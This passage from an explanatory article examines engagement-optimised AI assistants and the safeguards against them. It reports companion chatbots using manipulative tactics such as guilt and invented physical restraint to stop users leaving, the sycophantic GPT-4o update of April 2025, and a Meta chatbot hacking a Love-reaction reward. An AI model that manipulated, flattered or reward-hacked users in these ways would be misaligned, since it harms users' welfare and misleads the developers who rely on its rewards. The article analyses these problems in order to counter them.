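|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Before you go, there is one more thing | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| The companion demands an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| You're leaving already? | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| I exist only for you | 0.93 | 70.0 |

When a companion promised one more thing, people sent about 16 times as many messages as they did after a neutral goodbye. In a follow-up experiment, the promise made people more curious but did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Other tactics kept people writing partly out of anger. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and those messages would still count as continuation. Many participants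 were polite about it, even when the companion had described grabbing them.

A developer who also tracked retention might notice the harm from aggressive tactics, since participants expected to abandon an app that used them. The most effective tactic would probably go unnoticed, because it did not significantly increase their intention to stop using the app. But participants judged a single exchange with an imaginary app, and they might feel differently after an app had used the tactic on them ten times.

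### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

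A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. The memory and data changes had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test of the ratings reward alone, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. The ratings are also explicit feedback, so the episode doesn't directly test rewards based on continuation or rephrasing.

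OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had responded well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that the A/B test also measured how often people came back. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to continue conversations and to validate users. OpenAI went back to the March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had indicated that that version was also too sycophantic.

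The return rates matter because retention seems a safer goal than conversation length. In Chai's tests, retention improved most when the reward also took account of retries. Here, however, retention did not reveal the problem, at least over the days or weeks that an A/B test covers.

OpenAI has since said, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), that it cares more about whether users have done what they came for than about how much time they spend. It also said it had changed how it used feedback and was introducing reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But in October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target can influence which version a company releases, even though it isn't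 a training reward.

### When people use a product more and benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that such conflicts would remain even if a company cared only about its users' welfare and not about profiting from their attention, as long as it judged that welfare from their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

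In their model, a person consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive one takes the next item whenever that item is appealing. The reflective one weighs the value of continuing against doing something else, and its judgement defines what the person really wants. The model describes feeds of posts or videos, but each item could also be a chatbot's answer.

Let *v* be an item's average value to the reflective self, *W* the value of spending the time elsewhere, and *q* the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, the person stays only while the impulsive self is attracted, which happens with probability *p* for each item. Then

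expected session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*),

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*).

The first term in each line covers the time the person wants to spend, and the second covers the time after that. A higher *p* lengthens the session but reduces the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't visit.

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the results are:

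| *p* | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

A company that adjusts *p* to get the longest sessions therefore stops exactly where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it goes slightly further, its most engaged user suddenly quits. But better content can also produce sessions of length 10, with *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.9, and then the benefit is 10. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of the two products it has built.

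Content that attracts the impulsive self can also be more valuable. If *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, the user benefits most at *p* = 0.5, where the benefit is 6 instead of 5. Sessions are longest at about *p* = 0.9, where the benefit is again zero. An assistant's closing questions may work like this, because an occasional one reminds users of something they need, while one after every answer mostly takes up their time.

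The model assumes that people accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. If they overestimate the benefit, they may keep returning to a product that makes them worse off, and retention will still look good.

Evidence on whether heavy use of companions harms people is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that more intensive early use predicted lower later well-being, but only through continued heavy use, and the association was small. Unhappy people may also use companions more, although the analysis adjusted for initial well-being. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion or on word games. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. But the study assigned everyone a daily task, so it didn't test what happens when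 a chatbot induces people to stay longer than they intended.

### Why developers still use these signals

Reactions come from the people the assistant is meant to serve, and can reveal failures that developers didn't think to test for. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of the April update, which was released partly because users in the A/B test approved of it. Users complained almost immediately after the release, and their complaints helped to get the update withdrawn.

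These signals can be accurate when nobody is training on them. Han and colleagues used P[Love] to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them directly optimised for Love reactions. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. A developer could use such a model to spot a version that users will like less before releasing it, but would still need separate checks for accuracy and safety, since P[Love] mainly measures positive tone.

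If paid raters replaced users, a model would still have an incentive to please whoever gives the rating. Williams and colleagues point out that raters also have weaknesses a model can exploit. But a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal much more about what that person will reward.

### Safeguards

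Combining several rewards is the most common protection, but how well it works depends on how the developer combines them. Meta applied each reward to its own set of requests, so only P[Love] scored answers to requests in the Love set, and nothing penalized a pointless goodbye there. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high Love score only if the same answer also scores high for helpfulness. That should still permit "bye" when a user is leaving but not when they have just arrived. They did not test this, and instead limited the hacking by trying several weights and keeping the one on Love low. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer should repeat such checks whenever it adds a reward, because each new reward weakens the influence of the others.

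A second safeguard limits how far the model drifts. Training then maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log [P(*y* | *x*) / P₀(*y* | *x*)],

where *r* is the reward, P the model in training, P₀ a frozen copy of the original and β the strength of the limit. The average of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed.

This penalises rare behaviour more than common behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. The original BlenderBot sought information in 32.5% of its replies. The penalty for doing so in every reply could be as small as log(1/0.325), or 1.1, before multiplying by β. Meta's baseline said "bye" in 0.72% of messages, so the penalty for saying it every time would be at least 4.9. But the penalty for the increase Meta saw, to 2.8%, could be as small as 0.02. Meta's training did include a penalty, but one weak enough to let the model learn anything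 useful would hardly prevent that increase.

Developers can also correct a reward model for a known shortcut. Meta checked that P[Love] didn't score long messages much higher than short ones, and the chatbot's messages changed in length by no more than 2%. This works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* also lists ensembles, which combine several reward models so that an answer can't score well by exploiting a flaw in just one. If all the models learned from the same users' hearts, though, they will probably all give goodbyes high scores.

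No one can list every shortcut in advance, so developers need measures that aren't used in training. They can count the share of answers that end in a question or contain "bye", test accuracy, or have a language model look for the engagement tactics in *EUDAIMONIA*. The model is instructed to make an exception for users who explicitly asked for a chatty companion. After the April update, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

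Such measures must also cover the users a model might single out. If an assistant misleads 90% of a vulnerable 2% of users, a test on a representative sample of conversations will show a problem in only 1.8% of them. A test that leaves out the cues identifying those users may show no problem at all. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of request used in training, as well as running standard benchmarks.

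A company could survey users a day or a week later about whether an answer had worked or whether they were glad of the time they spent. By then, the spreadsheet user may have noticed the swapped dates. Unlike session lengths, the responses would be direct evidence about the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Even a small survey could show whether longer conversations go with more satisfaction or more regret for a given kind of request.

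Surveys have their own biases. Few people answer them, people who have quit are hard to reach, and someone who never discovers a mistake will still report being satisfied. The wording matters too, since the assistant people most want to talk to may not be the one they consider most objective. A late survey response, like retention, is hard to connect to a particular reply, so surveys are better suited to choosing between versions of an assistant than to training on individual replies. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but its 2025 posts don't explain how it measures this or whether the change reduced sycophancy.
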